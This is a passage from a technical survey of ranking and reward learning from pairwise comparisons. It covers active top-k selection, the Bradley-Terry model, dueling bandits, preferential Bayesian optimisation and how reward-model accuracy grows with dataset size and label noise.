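Tolerating a few mistakes greatly reduces the number of comparisons needed. If up to $h$ of the $k$ chosen items may be wrong, the number depends on the gap in win rate between the items in positions $k-h$ and $k+h+1$. When win rates are evenly spaced, that gap is $2h+1$ times as wide as the gap between neighbouring items. Accepting two wrong items therefore makes the gap five times as wide and cuts the number of comparisons by a factor of 25.

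A full ranking must put every pair of neighbouring items in the right order, so the number of comparisons needed depends on the smallest gap between neighbours. Win rates all lie between 0 and 1, so some neighbours among $n$ items must be within about $1/n$ of each other. An exact ranking from random pairs therefore takes at least order $n^3\log n$ comparisons.

Chen, Gao and Zhang (2021), in *Optimal Full Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons*, ask how accurate a ranking can be with fewer comparisons. They measure error as the number of pairs in the wrong order, divided by $n$. Suppose neighbouring Bradley-Terry scores are about $\beta$ apart, the scores span a wide range, and each pair is compared $c$ times on average. We learn much about an item's score only from opponents within a few points of it. There are roughly $1/\beta$ of these, so each item has about $c/\beta$ useful comparisons.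 Multiplying by the squared gap $\beta^2$ gives a signal of strength $c\beta$. When this is below 1, the error is of order $1/\sqrt{c\beta}$, so halving it takes four times as many comparisons. Above 1, the only remaining uncertainty is whether each item belongs above or below its close neighbours, and the error falls exponentially. They reach the best possible rate by sorting the items into groups of similar strength and then fitting scores within each group.

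### Choosing pairs in the light of earlier answers

Random pairs waste effort on items whose place is already clear. Active selection avoids this by choosing the next pair to compare in the light of the answers so far. The algorithm of Heckel and colleagues finds the top $k$ items as follows:

1. Compare every unsettled item with a random opponent from the whole list, and update its observed win rate.
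2. Sort the unsettled items by their observed win rates.
3. Accept an item if its win rate is clearly above that of the best item outside the provisional top $k$. Reject it if its win rate is clearly below that of the worst item inside.
4. Remove the settled items, reduce the number of places left to fill, and repeat until no items remain.

"Clearly" means by more than a margin that shrinks as the rounds go by. After $t$ rounds it is $4\alpha_t$, where

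$$\alpha_t=\sqrt{\frac{\ln\left(125\,n\ln(1.12\,t)/\delta\right)}{t}}.$$

The slowly growing logarithm of $t$ compensates for checking after every round. The margin is very conservative. With ten items and $\delta=0.05$, it is still 44 percentage points after 1,000 rounds, and Heckel and colleagues found that much smaller margins worked in simulations.

An item whose win rate is $\Delta$ away from the boundary leaves the contest after roughly $1/\Delta^2$ rounds. Adding up over the list, the number of comparisons is, apart from logarithmic factors,

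$$\sum_{i\le k}\frac{1}{(\tau_i-\tau_{k+1})^2}+\sum_{i>k}\frac{1}{(\tau_k-\tau_i)^2},$$

with the items numbered from best to worst. With random pairs, all $n$ items have to pay the price of the closest call. Here only the items near the boundary do.

Suppose neighbouring win rates are $1/n$ apart. An item $j$ places from the boundary of the top group then takes about $n^2/j^2$ comparisons. Because $1+\tfrac14+\tfrac19+\dots$ never exceeds 1.65, the total for all items is of order $n^2$. Choosing pairs at random takes of order $n^3$ comparisons. For finding the top 10 of 100 items, the two formulas give about 32,000 and 1,000,000 comparisons, leaving out constants and logarithms.

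How many comparisons active selection saves depends on how the win rates are spread. If the top $k$ items are all equally good and the rest are all equally bad, every item is the same distance from the boundary and active selection gains almost nothing. It also gains almost nothing for a full ranking with evenly spaced win rates, since each item has a close neighbour and needs on the order of $n^2$ comparisons by itself. Heckel and colleagues judged from the spread of win rates in two real surveys, one about environmental proposals for New York City and one about education policy, that active selection would have needed significantly fewer answers. With $k=1$ the task is to find the single best item, which calls for different methods if bad trials along the way are harmful.

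Finding an approximate ranking can require far fewer comparisons than finding an exact one. *Active Learning Ranking from Pairwise Preferences with Almost Optimal Query Complexity* (Ailon, 2011) gives an adaptive algorithm for preferences that may be cyclic (A over B, B over C, C over A), in which case no ranking agrees with all of them. The algorithm finds a ranking with only slightly more disagreements than the best possible one, and the number of comparisons it uses for $n$ items grows as $n$ times a power of $\log n$.

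### What the Bradley-Terry assumption saves

Counting wins does not use the Bradley-Terry model. Heckel and colleagues proved that using the model's exact formula for people's choices can reduce the number of comparisons needed by at most a logarithmic factor when choices are noisy, meaning that every probability stays well away from 0 and 1. The same holds for the Thurstone model.

Their proof gives a minimum number of comparisons for any reliable method, even one that has been told the formula. Apart from a constant and a factor for the required confidence, that minimum is the same sum of inverse squared gaps that the counting algorithm achieves. They also show that the Bradley-Terry lists are not an easy special case, because any set of win rates that noisy choices can produce is also possible under the model. Intuitively, separating two items of nearly equal strength requires detecting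 a small difference in how often they win. The number of comparisons needed is about one divided by the square of that difference, whoever the opponents are, and knowing the formula doesn't make the difference larger.

Near-certain choices are an exception. If the better item always wins, a sorting method can find the top item with order $n\log n$ comparisons, whereas the counting algorithm needs order $n^2\log n$. Two items next to each other in the ranking beat almost exactly the same opponents, so their win rates differ by only $1/(n-1)$. Counting wins against random opponents therefore makes them look nearly tied, although a single direct comparison would show which is better. The proven minimum also becomes a weaker guarantee as choices become more predictable. For the Bradley-Terry model, its constant is 0.164 when all probabilities lie between 37.5% and 62.5%, and 0.07 when they lie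 between 25% and 75%.

In simulations with ten items, Heckel and colleagues compared their counting algorithm with two others whose guarantees hold under the Bradley-Terry model. The Bradley-Terry algorithms needed fewer comparisons when the largest winning probability was very close to 1, and more otherwise. The researchers then replaced a fraction of the model's probabilities with random numbers. Even when the fraction was small, the Bradley-Terry algorithms needed many more comparisons and often chose the wrong item, while the counting algorithm stayed within its permitted error rate.

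Shah and Wainwright saw something similar with pairs chosen at random. They simulated 500 items and looked for the top 125 using counting and Spectral MLE, which assumes the Bradley-Terry model. Both always found them when the model held. When one item was changed so that it beat everything in the top quarter and lost to everything else, only counting still found the top 125. Counting also made fewer errors on three sets of answers from online workers, who compared distances between cities, the pitch of piano keys and the number of spelling mistakes in texts. Those lists had only 8 to 16 items, so they are weaker evidence than the simulations.

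The Bradley-Terry model can still be useful. These failures are of particular algorithms, and replacing a probability with a random number severely violates the model for that pair, even if few pairs are affected. Unlike counting, the model can also correct for unequal opponents when the pairs are not random, and predict how often one item will beat another. But for someone who only wants a ranking and can choose the pairs, it saves few comparisons and carries a real risk of failure.

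### When the items have a known structure

All the results so far assume the items are unrelated, so comparing A with B reveals nothing about C unless someone also compares C with one of them. Jamieson and Nowak showed how much changes if we know in advance how the items resemble one another. They give each item a known position in a space of $d$ dimensions and assume that a person ranks the items by their distance from an unknown ideal point. For example, coffees might be positioned by strength and sweetness, and a drinker prefers whichever of two coffees is closer to their ideal.

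Each comparison now has a geometric meaning. Draw the line halfway between two coffees, and the drinker's choice reveals which side of it the ideal point is on. The $n(n-1)/2$ possible comparisons give about $n^2/2$ such lines (or planes, in more dimensions), which cut the space into regions. Everyone whose ideal point is in the same region has the same ranking. Since $N$ cuts divide a $d$-dimensional space into roughly $N^d/d!$ regions, the number of possible rankings is about

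$$\frac{n^{2d}}{2^d\,d!}.$$

100 coffees in two dimensions have about 12 million possible orders, compared with about $10^{158}$ for 100 unrelated items. Each comparison gives at most one bit of information, so the minimum number of comparisons falls from 525 to 24.

Their algorithm comes close to the minimum. It adds the items in random order and works out how each new one compares with every item already placed, asking a question only when the earlier answers and the known positions don't already imply the result. Once $k$ items are in place, the ideal point is confined to a small region, and the chance that a new line crosses it is at most proportional to $d/k^2$. The new item has $k$ possible opponents, so it needs about $d/k$ questions on average. Adding this up over all the items gives an average total proportional to $d\log n$, though some unlucky arrangements in two or more dimensions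 need at least $n-1$ comparisons. In simulations with 100 items and up to 100 dimensions, the number of questions never exceeded twice the theoretical minimum.

Choosing pairs at random loses nearly all of this advantage. At least $d$ lines enclose the region that contains the ideal point, and the ranking remains uncertain unless we ask about all of them. If we compare a random fraction $f$ of the pairs, the chance of asking about all these lines is at most about $f^d$. For an even chance of finding the exact ranking, we would need at least 71% of all pairs in two dimensions and 93% in ten.

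The figure of $d\log n$ also relies on error-free answers. If mistakes are independent, repeating each question and taking the majority answer raises the number of comparisons to order $d\log^2 n$, with a constant that grows as the answers get closer to random. Repetition doesn't help if a single judge makes the same mistake every time, which may happen. Jamieson and Nowak deal with this by asking the judge to compare both items with others that probably lie between them in the ranking. If the judge puts A above C and C above B, that counts as a vote for A over B.

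They tested this version on human judgements of how similar 100 audio signals were. With the signals placed in two dimensions, the algorithm asked for 14.5% of the comparisons on average, and its rankings disagreed with 31% of the judges' answers. Rankings taken directly from the two-dimensional positions, which the researchers had computed from the full set of similarities, disagreed with 23%. Most of the error therefore came from judgements that the two-dimensional positions could not reproduce, and asking more questions would not have removed it. The method also needs the positions before it starts, whereas a reward model has to learn from the comparisons which features of an output matter.

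## Searching for the best option with few comparisons

Researchers have also used active selection to search for a single good option when tuning search engines, computer animations and robots. Some of these searches need only tens of comparisons, because the researchers assume that similar options have similar scores.

### Dueling bandits

A search engine can mix the results of two ranking methods into one list and infer from a user's clicks which method that user prefers. Real users have to put up with the results of these comparisons, so Yue and Joachims (2009), in *Interactively Optimizing Information Retrieval Systems as a Dueling Bandits Problem*, looked for ways to find a good method without showing people clearly bad results. The name "dueling bandits" comes from an older problem in which a gambler chooses among slot machines, or one-armed bandits. In the dueling version, the gambler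 plays two machines at a time and learns only which one did better.

Among $K$ options, a *Condorcet winner* is one that beats each of the others more than half the time. If option 1 is the Condorcet winner, its advantage over option $i$ is $\Delta_i=P(1\succ i)-\tfrac12$, and comparing $i$ with $j$ adds a *regret* of $(\Delta_i+\Delta_j)/2$. For example, if the best option would beat one member of the pair 70% of the time and the other 60%, the regret is 0.15. Total regret stops growing only when the algorithm compares the winner with itself, which for a search engine means showing everyone the best results.

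The Condorcet winner does not always have the highest win rate. Suppose A beats both B and C 55% of the time, and B beats C 95% of the time. A is the Condorcet winner, but B has a win rate of 70% against A's 55%, so counting wins would select B. This cannot happen under the Bradley-Terry or Thurstone model. Zoghi, Whiteson and colleagues (2013), in *Relative Upper Confidence Bound for the K-Armed Dueling Bandit Problem*, prefer the Condorcet winner because users who had to choose between A and B would choose A. Their algorithm works whenever a Condorcet winner exists:

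1. For each pair, take the share of comparisons that $i$ has won against $j$ and add a bonus of $\sqrt{\alpha\ln t/n_{ij}}$. Here $t$ is the number of comparisons so far, $n_{ij}$ is the number between these two options, and $\alpha$ is a constant above one half. The sum is an optimistic estimate of how often $i$ beats $j$.
2. Choose as champion an option whose optimistic estimates are all at least 50%, so that it could still be the best. If there are several, choose one at random.
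3. Choose as its opponent the option with the highest optimistic estimate against the champion.
4. Compare the two, update the estimates and repeat.

Suppose that after 1,000 comparisons in total, an option has lost 60% of its 200 comparisons with the champion. With $\alpha=0.51$, the optimistic estimate of its chance of beating the champion is 40% plus a bonus of 13%. The total of 53% is above 50%, so the option is still a plausible challenger. The algorithm sets every option's estimate against itself to 50%, so it compares the champion with itself only when no rival has a plausible chance of being better.

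Yue, Broder and colleagues (2009), in *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem*, proved that the lowest achievable regret over $T$ comparisons is of order

$$\frac{K}{\Delta}\log T,$$

where $\Delta$ is the best option's advantage over the second best. Ruling out an option at a disadvantage of $\Delta$ takes about $\log T/\Delta^2$ comparisons, each of which costs about $\Delta$, and there are $K-1$ options to rule out. Doubling the number of options doubles the regret, while extending a run from a thousand comparisons to a million also only doubles it. Their own algorithm achieves this rate under strong stochastic transitivity and a related condition, both of which hold in the Bradley-Terry and Thurstone models. Zoghi and colleagues need neither condition, but their bound adds up a term for every pair of options and so grows with $K^2$. Zoghi, Karnin and colleagues (2015), in *Copeland Dueling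 Bandits*, brought the rate back to $K\log T$. Their algorithms also work when there is no Condorcet winner, by looking for the option that beats the largest number of others.

Algorithms with these growth rates can still need many comparisons. According to *Regret Lower Bound and Optimal Algorithm in Dueling Bandit Problem* (2015), establishing that one option is worse than another takes about $\log T/d$ comparisons, where $T$ is the total number of comparisons in the run and $d$ is the KL divergence between that pair's results and a fair coin. In a run of 10,000 comparisons, that is about 460 if the better option wins 60% of the time and 25 if it wins 90%. Ruling out nine options that each lose to the best one 60% of the time would take more than 4,000. Zoghi and colleagues tested their algorithm on up to 64 ways of ranking documents, using simulated clicks, and it accumulated between a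 tenth and a fifth of the regret of the best earlier method. Those runs lasted up to 4.5 million comparisons, which a busy website could collect but one person could not make in an afternoon.

Yue and Joachims also considered options that vary continuously, such as the weights in a ranking formula. Their algorithm compares the current setting with a nearby one in a random direction, and takes a step in that direction if the new setting wins. With $d$ adjustable numbers, the regret grows at most in proportion to $\sqrt d\,T^{3/4}$, so halving the average regret can take 16 times as many comparisons. This is slow because the algorithm keeps only its current position and discards the results of earlier comparisons.

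### Predicting the scores of similar options

A *Gaussian process* keeps that information and spreads it to similar options. It is a probability distribution over functions, and here each function is one possible way of giving a score $f(x)$ to every setting $x$. The scores of any group of settings follow a joint normal distribution, and a formula called the kernel determines how strongly they are correlated. The simplest kernel that Chu and Ghahramani (2005), in *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes*, describe is

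$$k(x,x')=\exp\!\left(-\tfrac{\kappa}{2}\lVert x-x'\rVert^2\right).$$

If $\kappa=100$, settings 0.1 apart have a correlation of 0.61, and settings 0.3 apart have a correlation of only 0.01. A comparison then gives strong evidence about nearby settings and almost none about distant ones.

Chu and Ghahramani start from this distribution and update it with the Thurstone probability of each observed answer. The updated distribution has no exact formula. They approximate it by finding the most probable set of scores and fitting a normal distribution with the same curvature at that point, which statisticians call a Laplace approximation. The result is a predicted score $\mu(x)$ and a standard deviation $s(x)$ for every setting, including settings that nobody has compared. The predicted chance that someone chooses $x$ over $x'$ is

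$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(x)-\mu(x')}{\sqrt{2\sigma^2+v}}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the judge's noise and $v$ is the remaining uncertainty about the score difference. Suppose the predicted difference is 1 and $2\sigma^2=1$. The chance is 84% if the difference is known exactly, and 69% if $v=3$. The less evidence there is for a difference, the closer the prediction is to 50%.

### Choosing the next pair

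*Preferential Bayesian optimisation* uses these predictions to decide what to ask. Brochu, de Freitas and Ghosh (2007), in *Active Preference Learning with Discrete Choice Data*, wanted to help artists find the right look for a simulated material without having to understand parameters such as the "Fresnel reflectance coefficient". Their rule picks the setting with the highest expected improvement over the best predicted score so far, $\mu_{\max}$:

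$$\text{EI}(x)=(\mu(x)-\mu_{\max})\,\Phi(d)+s(x)\,\phi(d),\qquad d=\frac{\mu(x)-\mu_{\max}}{s(x)},$$

where $\phi$ is the standard normal density. This is the average amount by which $x$ would beat $\mu_{\max}$, counting zero whenever it falls short. A setting that merely ties with the current best but has a standard deviation of 1 has an expected improvement of 0.40. One that is 0.2 better with a standard deviation of 0.1 has only 0.20. The rule therefore picks the uncertain setting, which might turn out to be much better.

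Brochu and colleagues tested expected improvement on artificial functions of two, four and six parameters, with 50 comparisons per run and 20 runs each. They compared it with a rule that selects the most uncertain setting, which suits someone who wants to learn the whole function. With two parameters, expected improvement did better after 20 comparisons than the other rule after 50. It also found the optimum with four parameters, but neither rule found it with six. The simulated judge never made a mistake, so these results are probably optimistic.

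They also asked five people to find a target image among 38 materials by repeatedly clicking on whichever of two images looked more like it. Expected improvement took 8.6 clicks on average, compared with 17.9 for the most-uncertain rule and 18.4 for images spread evenly over the parameters. Showing people the 38 images one by one in random order would take 19.5 images on average to reach the target, so only expected improvement clearly helped.

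González, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Preferential Bayesian Optimization*, use a Gaussian process to model the result of each possible pair instead of the score of each setting. To choose a pair, they draw one random function from the updated distribution and pick the setting that would win most often if that function were true. They then pick the opponent for which the chance of winning is most uncertain. This chance can be well known even when the winner is unpredictable. If two settings have equal scores, for example, enough comparisons will show that each wins half the time, and there is nothing more to learn from comparing them.

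González and colleagues used a simulated judge that made mistakes in line with the Bradley-Terry model. They tested one function of one parameter and three functions of two, with 200 comparisons per run. Their method was consistently the best of those they tried. On one of the two-parameter functions, they also ran a bandit algorithm that treats about 900 settings as unrelated options. It took thousands of comparisons to approach the quality their method reached in 200. The expected-improvement method performed poorly in these tests, which they attribute to greedy choices and badly calibrated uncertainty.

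Theory partly explains why comparisons work so well here. In *Bayesian Optimization from Human Feedback*, Kayal, Vakili and colleagues (2025) proved a regret bound of order $\sqrt{\Gamma(T)\,T}$ under the Bradley-Terry model, where $\Gamma(T)$ is the most information that $T$ observations could give about the function. For common kernels, the number of comparisons needed to find a nearly optimal setting therefore grows at the same rate as the number of direct numerical measurements. The result leaves out constant factors, so a single comparison may still be much less informative than a measurement.

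The bounds get much worse as the number of parameters increases. *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization* (2026), which tunes a wearable walking aid to its user's preferences, gives a regret bound of order $\sqrt{\beta\,T(\log T)^{d+1}}$, where $\beta$ is a confidence factor and $d$ is the number of parameters. If we ignore $\beta$ and the constants and divide by $T$, the bound on average regret falls below 1 after about 93 comparisons with two parameters and about 2 billion with six. Real searches can do far better than a worst-case bound, but the failure of Brochu and colleagues' six-parameter test suggests that searching over more parameters is also hard in practice.

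### Learning how someone wants a car to drive

Another way to reduce the number of comparisons is to assume a simple formula for the score. *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) does this for driving, where each option is a trajectory, the complete path of a car over time. Sadigh and colleagues point out that people find it hard to demonstrate an aggressive manoeuvre, but can watch two trajectories and choose one.

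The designer first lists features of a trajectory $\xi$, such as its speed or its distance from other cars, and writes them as $\phi_1(\xi),\dots,\phi_d(\xi)$. The reward is a weighted sum,

$$r(\xi)=w_1\phi_1(\xi)+\dots+w_d\phi_d(\xi),$$

and only the weights are unknown. The algorithm keeps a probability distribution over possible weights, and each answer reduces the probability of weights that predicted the opposite choice. It generates the next pair of trajectories so that the answer will rule out as much of the distribution as possible. In a driving simulation, this approached the right reward faster than methods that did not choose their questions or did not generate their own trajectories. Sadigh and colleagues also proved a bound on the number of questions needed and tried the method with real people.

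The number of questions can be small because the formula has few weights to learn. With four weights and ten possible values for each, there are 10,000 combinations, and identifying the right one takes at least 14 error-free answers. But if the designer leaves out a feature that matters to passengers, such as sudden braking, no number of answers will give it a weight. In *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, Biyik, Huynh and colleagues replaced the weighted sum with a Gaussian process, which can represent more kinds of preference, although more flexible reward functions generally need more data.

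### Why these searches are less exposed to over-optimisation

With best-of-N and a fixed reward model, nobody checks whether the chosen output is good. In a preferential search, an overrated setting soon appears in a comparison because its predicted score is high. The judge rejects it, and the predicted scores of that setting and its neighbours fall. The mistake uses up a few comparisons but need not affect the final choice. The same loop can use a neural reward model instead of the Gaussian process.

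The comparisons also accumulate around the best candidates, which improves the predictions where they matter most. Brochu and colleagues point out that one model can fit the function worse overall than another but still fit the function's peak better.

Uncertainty estimates help distinguish a high score based on many comparisons from one that is mostly a guess. Expected improvement deliberately favours guesses, which works only because the next answer can correct a bad one. No comparison follows the final choice, so it should be a setting that has already done well in comparisons. In Brochu and colleagues' user study, every pair included the current favourite, so the judge kept checking the leading candidate. A search that returns a setting nobody has seen loses some of this protection.

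None of these experiments were designed to measure over-optimisation, but González and colleagues tracked the true value of the recommended setting after every comparison. Expected improvement did poorly in that test, which shows that besides asking about candidates, the search needs reasonable estimates of uncertainty and has to keep exploring.

### Many parameters, wrong kernels and inconsistent judges

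With many parameters, a few dozen comparisons leave most of the space unexplored. Brochu and colleagues report that uncertainty stayed high throughout their six-parameter test. This failure is safer than over-optimisation because the model's estimates show that the search is incomplete. The method of González and colleagues has an added difficulty because it models pairs, which doubles the number of inputs.

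Brochu, Brochu and de Freitas (2010), in *A Bayesian Interactive Optimization Approach to Procedural Animation Design*, tried a similar search on smoke animations. They showed people a target animation and asked them to find its settings by judging four animations at a time. Each parameter ran from 0 to 1. With four parameters, people ended up 0.22 from the target on average, compared with about 0.78 between two random settings. With 12 parameters, some of which people could also set by hand, the distance was 1.23, not much better than the 1.4 expected from random settings. Some parameters may have little visible effect, so the animations could have looked more alike than these distances suggest. Users began to give up after about 20 rounds without clear improvement, so asking many more questions was not an option.

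The kernel determines how far each answer generalises. If it assumes too much similarity between settings, the model becomes confident about settings unlike any the judge has seen, and the search may never try a better region. If it assumes too little, each answer affects only a tiny neighbourhood, and the search becomes almost as slow as one over unrelated options. In the animation study, searches took 12.4 rounds on average with kernel settings chosen by an expert, and 8.5 with settings learned from earlier users. One person's answers were too few to learn the kernel from. The Laplace approximation can also distort the model's uncertainty, and *Preferential Bayesian optimisation with Skew Gaussian Processes* (2020) argues that replacing it would improve González and colleagues' method.

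If the judge sees the final candidates, a wrong kernel is more likely to make the search miss a good option than settle on a terrible one. This is the main difference from optimising a fixed reward model, where a confident error in an unexplored region can determine the output.

Random inconsistency in a judge's answers mostly just increases the number of comparisons needed. Cycles of preference are harder to handle, since a single score per option cannot represent them. Zoghi and colleagues looked for cycles among their 64 ranking methods. The chance that a group of these methods had a consistent order from best to worst fell rapidly as the group got larger. Yet at every group size, more than 97% of groups had a Condorcet winner, a method that beat every other in the group, because most cycles were among the losers. Someone looking only for the best option can often ignore such cycles.

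A judge's consistent mistakes are more serious than random ones. If a judge always prefers a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, asking the judge about each candidate will steer the search towards confident wrong answers.

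## How a reward model's accuracy grows with comparisons

A preferential search keeps asking the judge about new candidates, whereas a reward model usually learns from one large batch of comparisons and must then score outputs that no judge has seen. The standard measure of how well it has learned is accuracy, the share of comparisons held back from training in which it scores the judge's choice higher, where random guessing would get 50%.

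### Scoring outputs that nobody has compared

People who rank whole language models can still give each one its own score, because each appears in many comparisons. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) cites a public leaderboard that had collected more than 1.7 million comparisons of 130 models, or about 26,000 for each model. An output of a language model typically appears in only one comparison, so $N$ outputs come with $N/2$ comparisons, and nothing links one pair to another. If each output had its own score, the best-fitting scores would be infinite, scores from different pairs could not be compared, and a new output would have no score.

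Sun and colleagues trace the solution to a 1973 paper by Springall, which replaced each item's separate score with a weighted sum of its known features. A sports analyst can use a team's funding and line-up to predict its strength before it has played. For text, the features can be an *embedding*, a list of numbers that a language model computes from a passage. Similar passages tend to have similar embeddings. When a judge prefers one summary to another, the weights change, and so do the scores of all other summaries with similar features, so most outputs can be scored without anyone comparing them.

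A modern reward model learns the features as well as the weights. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, describe the usual construction. A language model normally ends in a layer that predicts the next piece of text. Developers replace this layer with one that turns the network's internal state at the end of the output into a single number, the learned reward $r_\theta(x,y)$, where $\theta$ stands for everything adjustable in the network. Training then minimises the pairwise logistic loss,

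$$L(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}\left[\ln\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_\theta(x,y_w)-r_\theta(x,y_l))}}\right],$$

where $y_w$ is the output the judge chose and $y_l$ is the one the judge rejected. This is the Bradley-Terry log-likelihood with its sign reversed, averaged over the comparisons.

A pair with equal scores contributes 0.69 to the loss. If the chosen output is 2 points ahead, the pair contributes 0.13, and if it is 2 points behind, 2.13. The slope of the loss with respect to the score difference has magnitude $1-p$, where $p$ is the predicted probability of the judge's actual choice. The pair with the chosen output behind therefore affects the network about seven times as strongly as the pair with it ahead. Stiennon and colleagues started from their summarising model, gave the new layer random weights and trained on this loss. They then shifted the scores so that the human-written summaries averaged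 zero.

### How many comparisons a function needs

Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features, $r(x,y)=w\cdot\phi(x,y)$. The outcome of a comparison then depends only on the difference between the two outputs' features, $\Delta$, and fitting the weights is an ordinary logistic regression with $d$ unknowns. Let $M$ be the average of $\Delta\Delta^\top$ over the pairs. If most pairs are close to ties, each comparison has a Fisher information of about 1/4, and the errors in the weights after $m$ comparisons have covariance $\tfrac4m M^{-1}$. For a new pair of the same kind, the expected squared error in the predicted score difference is

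$$\mathbb{E}\left[\Delta^\top\tfrac4m M^{-1}\Delta\right]=\tfrac4m\,\mathrm{tr}(M^{-1}M)=\frac{4d}{m}.$$

A typical error of 0.2 therefore requires about 100 comparisons per feature, or 1,000 for ten features and 100,000 for a thousand. The formula does not include the number of outputs the language model could write. Scoring every output separately amounts to giving each one its own feature, which makes $d$ about as large as $N$. The formula holds only for pairs that resemble the training pairs, and an optimiser may well move to outputs unlike those in the training pairs.

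Neural networks can also learn curved functions of the features. Sun and colleagues proved a convergence rate for this case. They measure error by the KL divergence between the true and predicted choice probabilities, capped so that one overconfident mistake cannot make it infinite. Apart from constants, logarithms and the depth of the network, the error after $m$ comparisons is at most of order

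$$m^{-\frac{(1+\alpha)\gamma}{(1+\alpha)\gamma+d}}.$$

The result rests on four assumptions:

- The embedding is fixed, has $d$ numbers between 0 and 1, and contains everything about the text that affects the true reward.
- The true reward is a smooth function of the embedding. The constant $\gamma$ is roughly the number of times we can differentiate it.
- Near-certain choices are rare. The chance that one output's probability of winning is below $t$ is at most proportional to $t^\alpha$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1.
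- The network has bounded weights, most of them zero, and a size that suits the amount of data. Training also comes close to the best possible fit.

With $\alpha=1$ and $\gamma=2$, the exponent is $-4/(4+d)$. Halving the error then takes four times as many comparisons for an embedding of four numbers, and more than $10^{150}$ times as many for an embedding of 2,000 numbers. But if the reward is so smooth that $\gamma=d$, the exponent is $-2/3$ and halving the error takes only 2.8 times as many. The theorem therefore shows that the predictions converge, but it doesn't give a usable number of comparisons. Since real reward models learn a lot from tens of thousands of comparisons, people's preferences are probably fairly simple functions of a good embedding.

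### Learning curves and the size of datasets

Stiennon and colleagues measured an early learning curve with human judges. They trained seven reward models, with 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons of summaries. Each doubling of the comparisons added about 1.1 percentage points of accuracy, so the eightfold increase added only about 3.3. Doubling the size of the model added about 1.8 points, roughly as much as tripling the comparisons. If the trend continued, five more points would take about 1.5 million comparisons in total, and the first 64,000 took thousands of hours of judging. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance.

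How much accuracy rises with each doubling of the comparisons depends on the data. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, trained reward models with up to 7 billion parameters on four public datasets of 30,000 to 200,000 comparisons. On one of these, SafeRLHF, accuracy rose by 2.4–4.7% per doubling, and on all four the larger models gained less from each doubling. They also tested the models on RewardBench, a standard set of comparisons about chat, reasoning and safety, where more training data often made no difference and sometimes lowered scores. Training on 10,000 comparisons from SafeRLHF gave better results than training on 140,000 from a more general dataset, so relevance can matter more than quantity.

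Datasets have since become hundreds of times larger, mostly because developers stopped paying for each judgement. Wang and colleagues collected 15 million pairs of answers from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, counting the answer with more net votes as the winner. They trained models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters and measured the loss on other people's test sets. The results fell into three groups:

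- Some tests pair a sound answer with one that is well written but wrong or off topic. On these, the loss fell as a power law at every model size.
- On tests with a verifiable right answer, such as mathematics and coding, the 72-billion-parameter model improved throughout. The 7-billion model improved on some and got worse on others, and the smallest improved on none.
- On tests of people's or AI judges' subjective preferences, more comparisons did not help at any size.

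Wang and colleagues suspect that length partly explains the last result. Early in training, a model picked the winner 82% of the time when the winner was the longer answer and 57% when it was the shorter one. With more data, the second figure rose steadily while the first stayed about the same. As the model's bias towards length faded, its predictions became less accurate for judges who like long answers, so even fifteen million votes from one community may be of little use for predicting the tastes of another.

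Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, gathered 40 million comparisons from public datasets, many of them labelled by language models, and kept 26 million. People checked a small part under strict rules, and language models used these checked examples to relabel more. The team then filtered the rest with a reward model trained only on the human-checked comparisons. In tests on an early version of the data, adding 12 million unchecked comparisons to the small starting set gave no improvement. However, about 290,000 checked comparisons were enough for a reward model with 8 billion parameters to beat the best earlier open one, which had 70 billion, on average across six benchmarks.

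Many experiments still use far smaller datasets and replace the human judge with a gold reward model. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) reports a recent example.

| Work | Comparisons | Source of the judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | 64,832 | Hired judges |
| Wang and colleagues, 2025 | About 15 million | Votes on StackExchange |
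| Liu and colleagues, 2025 | 26 million, selected from 40 million | Public labels, checked by people and language models |
| Aouad and colleagues, 2026 | 600 to 300,000 | Gold reward model with 70 billion parameters |
| Raychev and colleagues, 2026 | About 21,800 | Gold judge with 32 billion parameters |

### What limits accuracy

Judges disagree, so no reward model can predict every choice. In Stiennon and colleagues' project, two researchers comparing the same summaries agreed 73% of the time. If a share $q$ of judges favours the more popular output of a pair, a reward model that always gives that output the higher score matches a random judge with probability $q$, while two random judges agree with probability $q^2+(1-q)^2$. If $q$ is the same for every pair, 73% agreement means that $q$ is 84%. If judges are instead unanimous about some pairs and evenly split on the rest, the best possible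 accuracy is 73%. The best possible accuracy therefore lies between 73% and 84%, so a reward model that scores 73% may already have reached it or may be as much as 11 points below it.

Clearer instructions can raise agreement, and better tools can make the labels more correct. Liu and colleagues had the same people label three similar sets of comparisons in three ways. Labels based only on the conversation and the two answers raised the average benchmark score by 0.4 points from a baseline of 71.0. Telling the judges what kind of task it was and what to look for increased the gain to 1.1 points. The gain was 3.2 points with a full protocol, which required judges to use a search engine for factual claims and let them have code run for them.

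Reward models can tolerate many random mistakes in the labels. If 30% of labels are flipped at random, an output that would have won 90% of the time wins 66% of the time. It is still the likelier winner, but its lead over 50% falls from 40 percentage points to 16. By the formula for two items, detecting the lead then takes about six times as many comparisons. Shen and colleagues flipped 30% of the labels in their four datasets, and the reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their accuracy. The models' predicted probabilities moved towards 50%, showing that the scores had moved closer together. Under a KL penalty, smaller score differences have the same effect as a larger $\beta$, so the optimised policy would move less. None of this applies to mistakes that all the judges share.

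Accuracy also depends on the number of distinct pairs compared. Asking five people about one pair gives a more reliable answer for that pair, but all five answers concern the same feature difference $\Delta$. In the linear model, 10,000 comparisons of 2,000 distinct pairs can determine at most 2,000 weights. This limit doesn't matter with ten features, where repeated answers are about as informative as new pairs, but new pairs are more useful with thousands of features.

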